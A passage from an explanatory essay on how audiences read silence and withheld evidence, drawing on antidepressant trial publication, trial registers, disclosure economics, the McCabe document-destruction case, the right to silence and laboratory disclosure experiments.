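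Now suppose doctors believe there is an even chance that the company has since run a decisive second trial, which it would publish only if the drug proved good. When they hear nothing more, the chance that the drug is good falls from one third to one fifth, and they stop prescribing it. To keep them prescribing, the company would need a first trial strict enough that only 20% of bad drugs pass. A company that never ran a second trial also loses its sales, though patients may benefit if the suspicion leads to stricter trials.

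Dai and colleagues prove that a company can be worse off in every equilibrium than if it could promise to run no more trials. This requires observers to be sufficiently unsure how many more trials the company could run. If everyone knows that it can run at most three more, it can prove that it is hiding nothing by running three uninformative trials and publishing them all. The company must also have something to gain from another result, which it doesn't if the first already leads doctors to prescribe widely.

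### The missing antidepressant trials

Readers of medical journals normally can't tell how many trials went unpublished, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can, at least for drugs that companies want to sell. A company must register every trial it intends to use to support its application, state in advance how it will measure and analyse the outcome, and later submit the results, including raw data.

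Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these files to check what the journals had published. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. For the older drugs, they relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They then searched for an article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturers when they couldn't find one.

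| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| **Questionable** | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Negative** | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials looked positive, or 94%. The FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs did work better than placebo on average, but the benefit looked about a third larger in the journals, at 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31. Each of the 12 drugs looked better in print than in the FDA's files. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgement, the outcome the company had named in advance was not statistically significant. Nine of them left it out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result.

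For anyone who had the FDA's list of trials, a missing article was strong evidence that the trial was not positive. Turner and colleagues found no article for 61% of the trials that were not positive, compared with 3% of those that were, a likelihood ratio of about 23. A doctor without the list could not make this inference, because nothing in the journals showed that the 23 missing trials existed. Even a positive article was less reliable than it looked, since the FDA judged only 37 of the 48 trials published as positive to be so.

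Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies never submitted the papers or journals rejected them. A missing article was therefore much better evidence about the trial's result than about anyone's honesty.

*Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that 32 had no article of their own. Nine of these were completely unpublished, and the other 23 appeared in articles that combined several trials. The pooled articles reported whether the drug beat placebo in the individual trial for only 22% of the trials that had no other publication, so a reader could come across a trial repeatedly without learning that it had failed. One trial of the antidepressant duloxetine appeared in 44 pooled articles.

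### What registration has changed

The FDA's files helped only by accident, since the agency kept them to decide on approvals and researchers had to seek them out. Public registers, by contrast, give everyone the list of trials. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004, a group of leading medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law required many trials to be registered and their sponsors to post basic results.

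Registration has to come before the results, or a researcher can register only the trials that went well. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review of exercise programmes after knee replacement, finds almost no average benefit in trials registered in advance (0.06 standard deviations). Trials registered afterwards showed a large benefit (0.67), as did unregistered ones (0.59). Selective reporting may not explain the whole gap, because the trials registered in advance also tended to have better methods. There were also only nine of them.

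*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up covering 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, provides the best comparison over time. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 others (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The exaggeration of the average benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Nonpublication had become rarer, but it still suggested that a trial had not been positive, since none of the six unpublished trials was.

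Registration probably explains some of the improvement, but lawsuits and the embarrassment of the 2008 findings may also have changed behaviour. Evidence from other fields also suggests that registration helped. *The relationship between study findings and publication outcome in anesthesia research* reports that publication bias fell markedly after registration became mandatory but did not disappear. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a benefit, and later trials were more likely to find no effect. Either pattern could partly reflect other changes in how researchers ran trials.

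The system has worked least well at getting results posted. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports a median delay in posting results on ClinicalTrials.gov of 29 months for 2007 and 10 months for 2020, although the 2020 figure may be too low if the slowest sponsors have yet to report. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 40.9% of 4,209 trials due to report in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues report that by 2022 the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

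The FDA (2026) calculated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting rules had no results on the register. On March 30, 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. In October, it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, but the 29.6% figure doesn't measure how often they do so, because it includes every overdue trial, whatever its outcome or the reason for the delay.

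Sponsors seem to be better at completing studies and publishing the results when a regulator has asked for them. In July 2026, RAPS's *Study*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, described research on studies that the FDA had requested when it approved a drug. Sponsors had completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and had published the vast majority of the results. Although these are follow-up studies, doctors don't have to guess whether they exist.

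Europe has required trial sponsors to post results on a new register since 2022. A team led by Till Bruckner, who runs a transparency campaign, checked the first 234 trials whose results were due. According to Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, 116 had reported on time, 20 late, and 98 had made no substantive results public. The team also found 47 documents presented as results that omitted a main outcome, the number of participants, or both.

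*European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the agency was publishing the share of results that were overdue, which it put at under 10%. Some of the improvement since the study may be real, because the agency had begun sending more reminders. But regulators apparently still don't check whether the documents contain the required data, so a sponsor that uploads an empty report may count as having disclosed.

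## What does it cost to hold silence against people?

A party that expects its silence to count against it can prepare by not gathering evidence, by destroying it before anyone has a right to ask for it, or by keeping far more than anyone will ever need. An innocent person with no evidence to show can't do any of this and may look guilty.

### Choosing not to know

Suppose again that a seller's product is equally likely to be at any of five levels, each worth £1 more to buyers than the one below. This time the seller doesn't know the level, but can find out with a free test that nobody else sees. If the seller may hide the result, testing can only help, because a good result raises the price and a bad one can be hidden. Buyers know this, so they assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding something. That suspicion pushes every seller to test, and unraveling then leads them to disclose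 their results.

Now suppose a law makes sellers publish every test they run, and sellers obey it. A seller who publishes nothing can't have tested, so buyers have no reason for suspicion and pay £3. Testing would also bring £3 on average, but with a risk of getting only £1. A seller who dislikes risk, or finds the test a slight nuisance, won't test. The law stops sellers hiding results, but it also removes the suspicion that had made them test. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) is the standard source for this reversal.

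Most tests cost money. The economist Joseph Farrell in 1986, and Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, studied sellers who must decide whether a test is worth paying for. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers pay the quality they expect, and silent sellers get a price of *s*. A seller who tests and may hide the result gets the true quality if it is above *s*, and *s* otherwise, which averages (1 + *s*²)/2. The gain over not testing is therefore:

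**(1 − *s*)² / 2**

The gain is 0.125 if buyers think nobody tests, since *s* is then 0.5, and 0.5 if they think everybody tests, since *s* is then 0. So every seller buys a test that costs less than 0.125. When the cost is between 0.125 and 0.5, either belief can be self-fulfilling. At a cost of 0.3, nobody tests if buyers assume that nobody does, and sellers average 0.5. But if buyers assume that everybody tests, every seller has to test, and sellers average only 0.2 after paying for it.

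In this example the testing is pure waste, since the products would have sold anyway. Shavell concludes that sellers who are free to stay silent put too much effort into acquiring information, and that requiring them to disclose is better. Buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent when their information is socially useful. An oil company, for instance, has little reason to survey a farm it might buy if it must tell the farmer about any oil before making an offer.

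In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. For a given amount of testing, consumers are better off if firms must disclose the results, because the results help them decide whether to buy. But firms test more when they can hide bad results. Suppose 20% of firms test under a duty to disclose and 60% test without one, and half of all tests bring good news. With the duty, consumers hear good news about 10% of products and bad news about another 10%. Without it, they hear good news about 30% and have to guess at the rest. Which rule is better depends on what each kind of news is worth and what the extra tests cost.

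Polinsky and Shavell find an exception. If firms must compensate consumers for all harm, however careful the firms were, consumers don't need to know the risk, and the two rules are equivalent.

Polinsky and Shavell note that, even under a duty to disclose, consumers would take a firm's decision not to test as a sign of above-average risk if firms have a hunch about the result. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) shows that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, as many homeowners and AI developers do.

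Sellers can often choose whether to run a test and which one to run. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that in equilibrium the tests and the disclosure policy minimize the value of a silent seller's asset. As a result, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A regulator could improve matters and reduce the money spent on testing by making the test harder to pass.

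In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026), a firm secretly designs its own tests, runs as many as it can, and shows whichever results it likes. In the paper's example, half of all products are good, and a customer adopts a product only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. If the firm could run one public test and commit to publishing the result, its best choice would be a test that every good product and a third of bad ones pass.

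Suppose instead that the firm is certain to be able to run one test, and after each test has an even chance of being able to run another. The customer doesn't know how many tests it ran. In equilibrium, the firm uses a stricter test, which only 20% of bad products pass, and repeats it as often as it can. A third of bad products then pass at least once, so a published pass still means a 75% chance that the product is good. The firm does exactly as well as it would with the public test, and the customer is no worse informed.

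That result is more optimistic than the one in Dai and colleagues' model, where a drug company's sales collapsed because doctors suspected a hidden second trial. Dai and colleagues assume that the company has already committed to a public trial, and they place stricter limits on what observers may believe. In Arieli and Stewart's model, the firm can build the suspicion into the design of its test. Their result also requires an outcome bad enough to punish the firm for showing the wrong thing, and it assumes that repeated tests are free.

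### Destroying it early

Rolah McCabe, a smoker with lung cancer, sued British American Tobacco's Australian company in Victoria. She alleged that the company had known cigarettes were addictive and dangerous and had aimed its advertising at children, but many of the documents that might have proved this were gone.

The company had kept the documents while it was fighting two earlier smokers' cases. When those ended in March 1998, it faced no Australian lawsuit over smoking-related disease for the first time since 1990. It then lifted its order to preserve documents. The courts called the period that followed one of "frantic activity." The company destroyed paper files as well as CD-ROMs with images of some 30,000 documents, and the trial judge, Justice Eames, found that it deliberately kept no record of what it had destroyed. Cameron and Liberman (2003) describe the litigation in *Destruction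 of Documents Before Proceedings Commence*.

In March 2002, Eames struck out the company's defence. He concluded that McCabe could not get a fair trial because of the company's failures in handing over documents during the case and its earlier destruction of documents. A jury then awarded her A$700,000. She died that October, and about six weeks later the state's Court of Appeal overturned the ruling. It reasoned that a company has a right to manage its own documents, even when it can foresee being sued. If a company destroys documents before a case begins, a court may draw adverse inferences, but it may go further only if the destruction was an attempt to pervert the course of justice or a contempt of court. McCabe's lawyers had not argued either. The judges also thought the remedy excessive, because it meant she did not even have to prove that she had smoked the company's cigarettes.

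An adverse inference would probably have been a poor substitute for the documents. In one of the earlier cases, documents had carried ratings, with a 5 meaning a "knockout" blow to the company. A jury might infer that some missing files were damaging, but it couldn't infer what a particular executive knew in a particular year. Cameron and Liberman argue that the court should have asked whether a fair trial was still possible, rather than whether the company had broken an obligation. They suggest that a court could also make the company disprove allegations the missing documents would have helped to settle.

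In July 2003, a former in-house lawyer, Frederick Gulson, swore that the company's "document retention policy" was meant to get rid of sensitive documents "under the guise of an innocent housekeeping arrangement". The governments of Victoria and New South Wales moved to intervene in an appeal to the High Court of Australia, but the court declined to hear the appeal. In 2006, Victoria made it a crime to destroy a document to keep it out of a legal proceeding where it is reasonably likely to be needed. A companion law lets judges in civil cases respond to missing documents in several ways, including reversing the burden of proof.

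Routine shredding can hide the deliberate destruction of damaging files because it can destroy good and bad documents alike. If a company shreds everything after five years, the absence of a particular file is no more informative than if the archive had flooded. The company's decision to adopt the policy may still be informative, since companies with the most to hide have the most to gain from it. Suppose 40% of companies with damaging files adopt such a policy and 20% of the others do so to save space. Adopting the policy then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of damaging files, and an outsider can infer no more than that from any file it destroyed. A harsher rule against missing files makes early shredding more attractive if it applies only once a lawsuit is expected.

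Extending the duty to preserve evidence further back in time can instead lead companies to keep useless records. Suppose a set of routine records contains nothing of interest, would cost £20,000 to store and search, and has a one in 1,000 chance of being requested by a future opponent. If their absence would lose the company a £50 million case, destroying them has an expected cost of £50,000, so it pays to keep them, even though nobody learns anything from them. Much of the expense comes later, when lawyers have to read all the records. The Court of Appeal in McCabe's case had some sympathy with this concern, observing that producing documents is likely to be very onerous for any large business.

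Before Rule 37(e) took effect, US companies complained that they had to keep everything for fear of losing a case over a missing file. Employees may also respond by writing less down, which saves on storage but leaves no evidence of what they didn't record.

### Why might innocent people need a right to silence?

In a US criminal trial, jurors may not hold it against the defendant that he didn't testify. The Supreme Court held this in *Griffin v. California* (1965), because the inference would penalize the defendant for using a constitutional right. As *The Extraordinary Trajectory of Griffin* (2017) recounts, the Court objected that the inference "cuts down on the privilege by making its assertion costly".

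The rule is different outside criminal trials. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), a prison discipline case, the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed a wider rule that the Constitution does not forbid adverse inferences against parties to civil cases who refuse to respond to evidence against them. *Legal Consequences of Asserting the Fifth Amendment in Non-criminal Cases* describes *Baxter* as the leading case for every proceeding other than a criminal trial or sentencing. According to *The Impact of Adverse Inferences Drawn from a Party’s Failure to Testify* (2026), a party to a civil case can refuse to testify only where the answer might help to prosecute them. Otherwise the court can compel an answer.

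*Baxter* has limits. In a 1991 ruling reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, the Second Circuit treated it as allowing the inference where silence alone would not be enough to decide the case. California goes further and bars the inference in civil cases too, according to a 2015 ruling quoted in Alexi's *Is there any distinction between civil and criminal litigation*.

England has allowed some inferences from silence in criminal cases since the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. Section 34 applies when a defendant relies at trial on a fact he didn't mention when police questioned or charged him, and only if he "could reasonably have been expected to mention" it then. New Law Journal's *Criminal evidence* (2007) summarises a judge's advice to ask what the fact is, how the defendant explains not having mentioned it, and, if the explanation is unreasonable, whether guilt is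 the proper inference. Section 34 therefore doesn't cover a suspect who says nothing and later relies on no new facts.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that a right to silence helps only the guilty, because innocent people want to speak. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, accept that silent suspects are mostly guilty but argue that the right also helps the innocent. If silence counts against guilty suspects, they will lie instead, and their lies will make innocent suspects' true stories harder to believe.

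Suppose police question 150 guilty suspects and 50 innocent ones, and the evidence against each falls just short of proof. The innocent all say that they were at home. If staying silent would get them convicted, the guilty all say so too. Neighbours contradict 120 of the guilty and, by mistake, 10 of the innocent. Since 92% of the contradicted suspects are guilty, juries convict all 130.

Now suppose juries must ignore silence. A guilty suspect who claims he was at home risks being contradicted by the neighbour or a camera. If he says nothing, he goes free because the other evidence isn't enough to convict him. Once the guilty stay silent, juries can believe everyone who claims to have been at home, and conclude that the neighbour was mistaken about the 10 innocent suspects.

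An inference of guilt from silence would be perfectly accurate here, so the guilty would stop being silent if juries could draw it. The law therefore has to forbid it. But in this invented example, saving 10 innocent people means letting 120 guilty ones go free, which is a serious drawback. Seidmann and Stein acknowledge that the right to silence reduces convictions of the guilty, but they consider it preferable to punishing lies more severely than the crime itself or rewarding confessions with large reductions in sentence.

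Their argument applies when the evidence is of middling strength. When it is weak, innocent suspects don't need protection, and when it is overwhelming, guilty ones confess. *The Effects of a Right to Silence* (Seidmann, 2005) reaches similar conclusions in a formal model where suspects don't know what witnesses have reported.

The best evidence comes from England, where researchers studied interrogations at the same police stations before and after the 1994 Act. The share of suspects who answered no questions fell from 10% to 6%, and the share who refused some fell from 13% to 10%. Confessions did not change significantly. Seidmann and Stein infer that guilty suspects had switched from silence to lies, and some officers did complain of more "flannel". But the figures would look the same if innocent suspects who used to stay silent on their lawyers' advice had begun to tell the truth, and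 lawyers did change their advice. In Singapore, denials rose after suspects lost the right to silence, but confessions fell, which the theory doesn't predict.

Bibas (2003), in *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*, objects that most suspects don't behave as Seidmann and Stein's model requires. In the US, 80 to 90% talk to the police despite their right to silence. In one study he cites, about 46% denied guilt or said nothing incriminating and only 12% invoked their rights, so many guilty suspects are already lying, unless the police question a great many innocent people. Many others confess because they expect to lose and want a lighter sentence. Only about 6% of people charged with serious crimes went to trial in the surveys he used, but suspects in the model plan everything around a trial.

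Removing the right may still produce more lies, but this suggests that the effect is small. As a rough guess, suppose that 46 of every 100 suspects deny guilt and half of them are telling the truth. If removing the right led four silent suspects to falsely deny guilt instead, as the English figures might suggest, the share of true denials would fall from 50% to 46%. That would matter to some innocent suspects, though far less than in the example with the neighbour.

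Innocent suspects may also stay silent, which Seidmann and Stein leave out of their model. Someone with a criminal record may fear that testifying will reveal it, and a confused or forgetful person may expect to make a poor witness. Leshem, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, argues that the right to silence helps them directly by giving them a safer alternative to speaking. This defence of the right seems more robust because it doesn't depend on how the guilty respond, though both defences require jurors to obey the instruction to ignore silence.

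The case for giving civil defendants the right to silence is weaker. Seidmann and Stein's argument relies on the prosecution having to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which gives a silent suspect a decent chance of acquittal. If the other evidence puts the probability of wrongdoing at 70%, a silent defendant should win a criminal case but lose a civil one, even if the jury ignores the silence. A civil defendant in the wrong would therefore still be tempted to lie, and honest defendants would gain little credibility from the right.

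### Do larger penalties produce more disclosure?

Dye found that penalties for withholding evidence can reduce disclosure, because buyers who may receive damages pay more when a seller is silent. The table extends the earlier example, where half of all sellers have evidence, to larger penalties and to the decision whether to test. Expected damages are the payment multiplied by the chance that the seller is caught.

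| Expected damages, as a share of the buyer's overpayment | Share of existing results that sellers hide | What a seller gains by testing, before paying for the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 49% | 0.02 |
| More than 100% | 0% | 0 |

Once expected damages exceed the overpayment, every seller with evidence discloses it. If investigators catch one concealer in ten, damages must be more than ten times the overpayment to have this effect, so raising them from two times to five would not be enough.

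Penalties that reduce disclosure may still help buyers. In one version of Dye's model, the seller can spend money on improving the asset before finding out how good it is. Larger damages encourage the seller to spend more, because a better asset is less likely to produce a result worth hiding.

Liability for hiding bad news can also discourage firms from announcing good news, according to *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016). If investors expect a firm to disclose bad news for fear of a lawsuit, its silence reassures them, and the firm has less need to announce good news. Marinovic and Varas nevertheless find that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive.

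The bigger problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that penalties can remove the incentive to test. A seller who can hide bad results gains 0.17 by testing, but one who faces penalties high enough to force full disclosure gains nothing. The published version of Dye's article adds a seller who decides whether to gather information, because having none is another way to escape liability. If sellers stop testing, very large penalties can leave buyers knowing less than before, even though they eliminate concealment.

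One response is to require testing as well as disclosure of the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be best if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to order the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell cite US rules that required manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and to hold a flame to a mattress for 30 minutes but not to check whether the smoke was toxic.

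## Do real audiences treat silence as bad news?

Real audiences usually treat silence as bad news, but not as bad as they should. In laboratory games where silence tends to mean a low result, people lower their estimates by only about 60 to 70% as much as they should, unless they repeatedly find out how wrong they were. Filmgoers seem to make the same mistake. Shoppers and diners may too, but other explanations are harder to rule out outside the laboratory.

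### Guessing a hidden number

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin describe an experiment that closely resembles the five-level example. They brought 324 people, mostly undergraduates, to a laboratory at Harvard Business School to play 45 rounds in pairs, which made 7,290 pairings. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to the informed party, or *sender*, who could report it or stay silent. The observer, or *receiver*, saw either the true number or a blank space, and then guessed the number to the nearest half. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, while senders earned more the higher the guess was, whatever the number was.

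This design removed most of the innocent reasons for silence. Reporting was free, senders couldn't lie, and receivers knew that every sender had a number. If unraveling failed, the cause had to be how people reasoned or what they cared about.

Unraveling partly failed. Senders reported 11% of the 1s, 44.5% of the 2s, 81% of the 3s and over 90% of the 4s and 5s, whereas the theorem predicts that they will report everything above a 1. If "bad" means a 1 or a 2, senders hid 72% of bad numbers and 10% of good ones. Silence was therefore strong but not conclusive evidence of a bad number, with a likelihood ratio of about 7.

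Receivers who saw a blank guessed 2.24 on average in one version of the game and 2.28 in another. In a third version, where players learned the true number after every round, the average guess was 1.90. According to the theorem, all of them should have guessed 1. But that guess would have been wrong about half the time, because the senders weren't following the theorem either. Half of the silent senders had a 1, about a third had a 2, and the rest had a higher number.

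Without feedback, receivers' guesses were about 1.25 above 1 but only about 0.5 above the true average of the hidden numbers. The first gap shows how far the game was from full unraveling, which depends on senders as well as receivers, and the second shows how wrong the receivers were.

Other groups of players gave similar results. Jin and colleagues ran the game without feedback for another 212 people at New York University, and had 84 people at Harvard play with the numbers 1 to 10. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, ran a version for 60 people at the University of Maryland. The last column of the table shows how far receivers moved towards the true average from the guess they would make if silence meant nothing.

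| Version of the game | Guess if silence meant nothing | Average guess after silence | True average of the silent | Share of the needed adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, no feedback, fixed roles | 3 | 2.24 | 1.73 | 60% |
| Harvard, no feedback, changing roles | 3 | 2.28 | 1.80 | 60% |
| New York, no feedback, changing roles | 3 | 2.08 | 1.63 | 67% |
| Maryland, no feedback, fixed roles | 3 | 2.25 | 1.79 | 62% |
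| Harvard, ten numbers, no feedback, changing roles | 5.5 | 3.42 | 2.62 | 72% |
| Harvard, feedback, changing roles | 3 | 1.90 | 1.68 | 84% |
| The same, last 15 rounds only | 3 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 98% |

With ten numbers, the average error grew from about 0.5 to 0.8, but the scale was more than twice as long. These receivers did slightly better in proportion to the scale, even though full unraveling takes more steps of reasoning on a longer one.

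### Who was making the mistake?

Senders were mostly not to blame for the incomplete unraveling. At the end of the session, Jin and colleagues asked them what receivers had guessed when a sender disclosed nothing. In the two versions without feedback, the senders' average answers were 2.27 and 2.14, close to the actual averages of 2.24 and 2.28. More than 85% of senders' choices were consistent with their own answers.

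Given how receivers behaved, hiding low numbers was rational. Without feedback, receivers guessed 1.4 on average when a sender reported a 1, and almost 2.3 when the sender stayed silent. With a 2, the choice made little difference: the average guess was 2.22 if the sender reported it and 2.26 if the sender hid it. Senders accordingly reported a little under half of their 2s. Hiding a 3 or better cost senders money, and most avoided it.

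Receivers without feedback underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s. They thought that about 27% of senders with a 2 reported it, when about 42% did. If more senders had been hiding 2s and 3s, the average hidden number would have been higher, so this mistaken belief made a high guess look reasonable. Playing both roles didn't help, because in the version with changing roles, people who had hidden their own low numbers guessed just as high when other senders stayed silent.

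Carelessness explains little of the error. Receivers who made one more guess for ten times the usual money did about as badly as before. Some people guessed wrong even when the number was on the screen, perhaps from confusion or out of sympathy for a sender with a low number. Jin and colleagues used those errors to estimate how common both were, and found that confusion and sympathy couldn't explain the guesses after silence. In New York, 26 people guessed again with no sender's earnings at stake. If they had been guessing high out of kindness, their guesses should have fallen. The guesses rose slightly instead, but the group was too small to settle the matter.

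Receivers were also more divided than their average guess suggests. Jin and colleagues estimated how far each person ignored what silence revealed, which economists call naivety. Most people either understood silence well or treated it almost as if it meant nothing. A seller can therefore profit from staying silent if enough buyers are naive, even if others are not.

Senders' limits can also leave unraveling incomplete. Farina and Leccese cite an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which unraveling was incomplete even though a computer played the receiver, so no receiver could be naive.

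### What feedback taught

In the feedback version, receivers who learned they had guessed too high tended to guess lower after the next blank. In the last 15 rounds, their average guess was only about 0.03 above the truth. Senders responded by reporting more of their 2s, because a sender with a 2 does better by reporting it once silence leads to a guess of 1.5. Unraveling is supposed to proceed this way, but it hadn't finished when the game ended.

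Receivers seem to have learned what number to guess when a sender was silent, but not why that guess was right. After 45 rounds with feedback, they still thought that only 32% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when half had. Such knowledge may not carry over to a new situation. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper in which people had trouble applying what they had learned with one range of numbers to another.

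General statistics did not have the same effect as personal experience. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed some players how often everyone in the session had reported each number, which was enough to work out the average hidden number. In the next five rounds, guesses after silence didn't improve, and if anything they rose. In a VoxEU column about an earlier version of the study, the researchers had said that such a summary helped and suggested it as a realistic policy. The later result makes it doubtful that publishing disclosure rates would do much to correct naive audiences.

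How much buyers learn in ordinary markets probably depends on the product. Someone who buys cereal soon knows whether it is crunchy, but a diner may never find out how clean the kitchen was. People buy houses and cars too rarely to get much practice. There is some evidence that learning increases disclosure. Farina and Leccese cite research by Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos that found this effect in the streetcar industry of the 1890s.

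### Markets with competing buyers

Unraveling was more successful in older experiments. In *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) set up laboratory markets in which a seller could reveal an item's quality or make buyers bid blind. The assumption that buyers expect the worst of a blind item predicted behaviour well, though not at the start. The prices and quality of blind items both fell as the market went on.

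This result is more consistent with the Harvard one than it first appears. Naive buyers should be especially damaging in an auction, because the most optimistic bidder wins and sets the price. But a bidder who keeps overpaying can learn from it and has a reason to, like the receivers who got feedback. Jin and colleagues caution that auctions can introduce their own biases, so a price measures what buyers infer from silence less directly than a guess does.

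In two later market experiments, buyers did not know whether a seller had any information to disclose (King and Wallin, 1991, *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*; Dickhaut, Ledyard and colleagues, 2003, *Information management and valuation*). The second also included sellers with partial information and messages that revealed only part of what a seller knew. According to Farina and Leccese, the results were broadly in line with the theory.

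That supports the disclosure-threshold model, but the model is easier to satisfy than full unraveling because it requires less suspicion. In the five-level example where only half of all sellers have a certificate, the right price for a silent seller's product is about £2.57. A buyer who starts at £3 and makes only 60% of the needed adjustment will pay £2.74, which is 17p too much. With full unraveling, where every seller is known to have a certificate, the right price is £1 and the same buyer will pay £1.80, which is 80p too much. Moderate suspicion may just be a habit from everyday life, where silence often has an innocent explanation.

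In *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025) made buyers unsure how much verifiable information was available. The buyers adapted well and, if anything, became more sceptical. Koch and colleagues conclude that naivety may be less common when the situation prompts people to look closely.

### More than one thing to hide

A partial disclosure might prompt people to think about what is missing. If a firm reports its sales in New York but not in Boston, investors have an obvious reason to wonder about Boston. Farina and Leccese tested this idea by giving another 60 people a version of the game in which each sender had two numbers and could report both, one or neither. The receiver guessed each number separately.

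Senders expected partial disclosure to look suspicious. They thought receivers would guess 1.75 for a hidden number when the other was visible, compared with 1.97 when both were hidden. They also reported bad results more often, disclosing 33% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% in the one-number game.

The receivers didn't become more suspicious. Senders revealed exactly one number in 37% of rounds, and in 78% of those cases they hid the lower one. Yet receivers guessed an average of 2.6 for the hidden number, above both its true average of 1.83 and their guess of 2.25 in the one-number game. They seem to have treated the two numbers as unrelated, although the same person had chosen which to show. Senders who disclosed more because they expected shrewder receivers therefore gave up some earnings unnecessarily.

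Competition between senders can have a more reliable effect. Farina and Leccese discuss an experiment by Sheth in which senders hid less when receivers faced two of them and could choose which one to deal with. The senders expected receivers to deal more often with those who disclosed, but not to think worse of silence. Receivers can evidently put pressure on silent senders by going elsewhere, even if they misjudge what the silence means.

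Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared hiding evidence with choosing the best of it to show. Senders knew the truth and held verifiable but imperfect signals about it. Depending on the version, a sender could show at most one or three signals, and had either exactly that many, 10 or 50 to choose from. Receivers knew how many signals the sender had.

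When senders had no more signals than they were allowed to send, they often hid unfavourable ones, as in the earlier experiments. When they had more, they nearly always had enough good signals to reach the limit, so they had little reason to send fewer. Receivers trusted the signals less when senders had more to choose from, which shows that they understood the basic problem, but they were too optimistic in every version. Their errors about missing signals and hand-picked ones were similar in size, but hand-picking distorted their judgements more overall because it was much more common.

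Requiring senders to show the full number of signals therefore achieves little when they have many to choose from. Farina and colleagues' receivers knew how many signals the sender had, but real audiences often lack this information. A newspaper reader, for example, rarely knows how many stories the editor considered.

A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, withheld good signals when they knew that the truth was bad, because those signals would mislead receivers. Compulsory disclosure would force these senders to show the misleading signals, and simulations suggest that it could therefore do harm as well as good.

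### Films without reviews

Studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes withhold it. Filmgoers know the film exists, and a screening costs very little compared with a wide release, so neither doubt about whether the studio has a film to show nor the cost of showing it explains missing reviews well.

In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that withholding a film from critics before release was associated with 10 to 30% more domestic box-office revenue in a set of 1,303 widely released films. They note in a companion paper that films without advance reviews tend to be worse than average. If audiences understood this, withholding a film shouldn't raise its revenue. The 2012 study also found a pattern of disappointment among fans, as one would expect if people had overrated the films when they bought tickets.

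The main difficulty is that studios choose which films to withhold. They may choose films, such as horror sequels, whose audiences don't care about critics, and those films might have done well anyway. Brown and colleagues accept that selection may play some part. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, covering 856 films, provides some evidence against selection. The gain was 15% at domestic cinemas, but none in foreign markets or DVD sales. By the time a DVD comes out, anyone can read the reviews. If the withheld films had been more popular than their quality suggested, their DVDs should have sold better too.

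The draft also estimates that filmgoers reason only one or two steps ahead. In the five-level example, such a buyer would pay a silent seller £2 or £1.50 instead of £1.

The studios' behaviour is harder to explain. They opened only 7% of the films in the draft without reviews, so if withholding a bad film from critics raises revenue by 15%, they were passing up a lot of money. Perhaps they overestimated their audiences, like the senders with two numbers. Or perhaps they correctly judged that withholding would not work for most films, in which case the gain on the few they withheld shows little about the rest.

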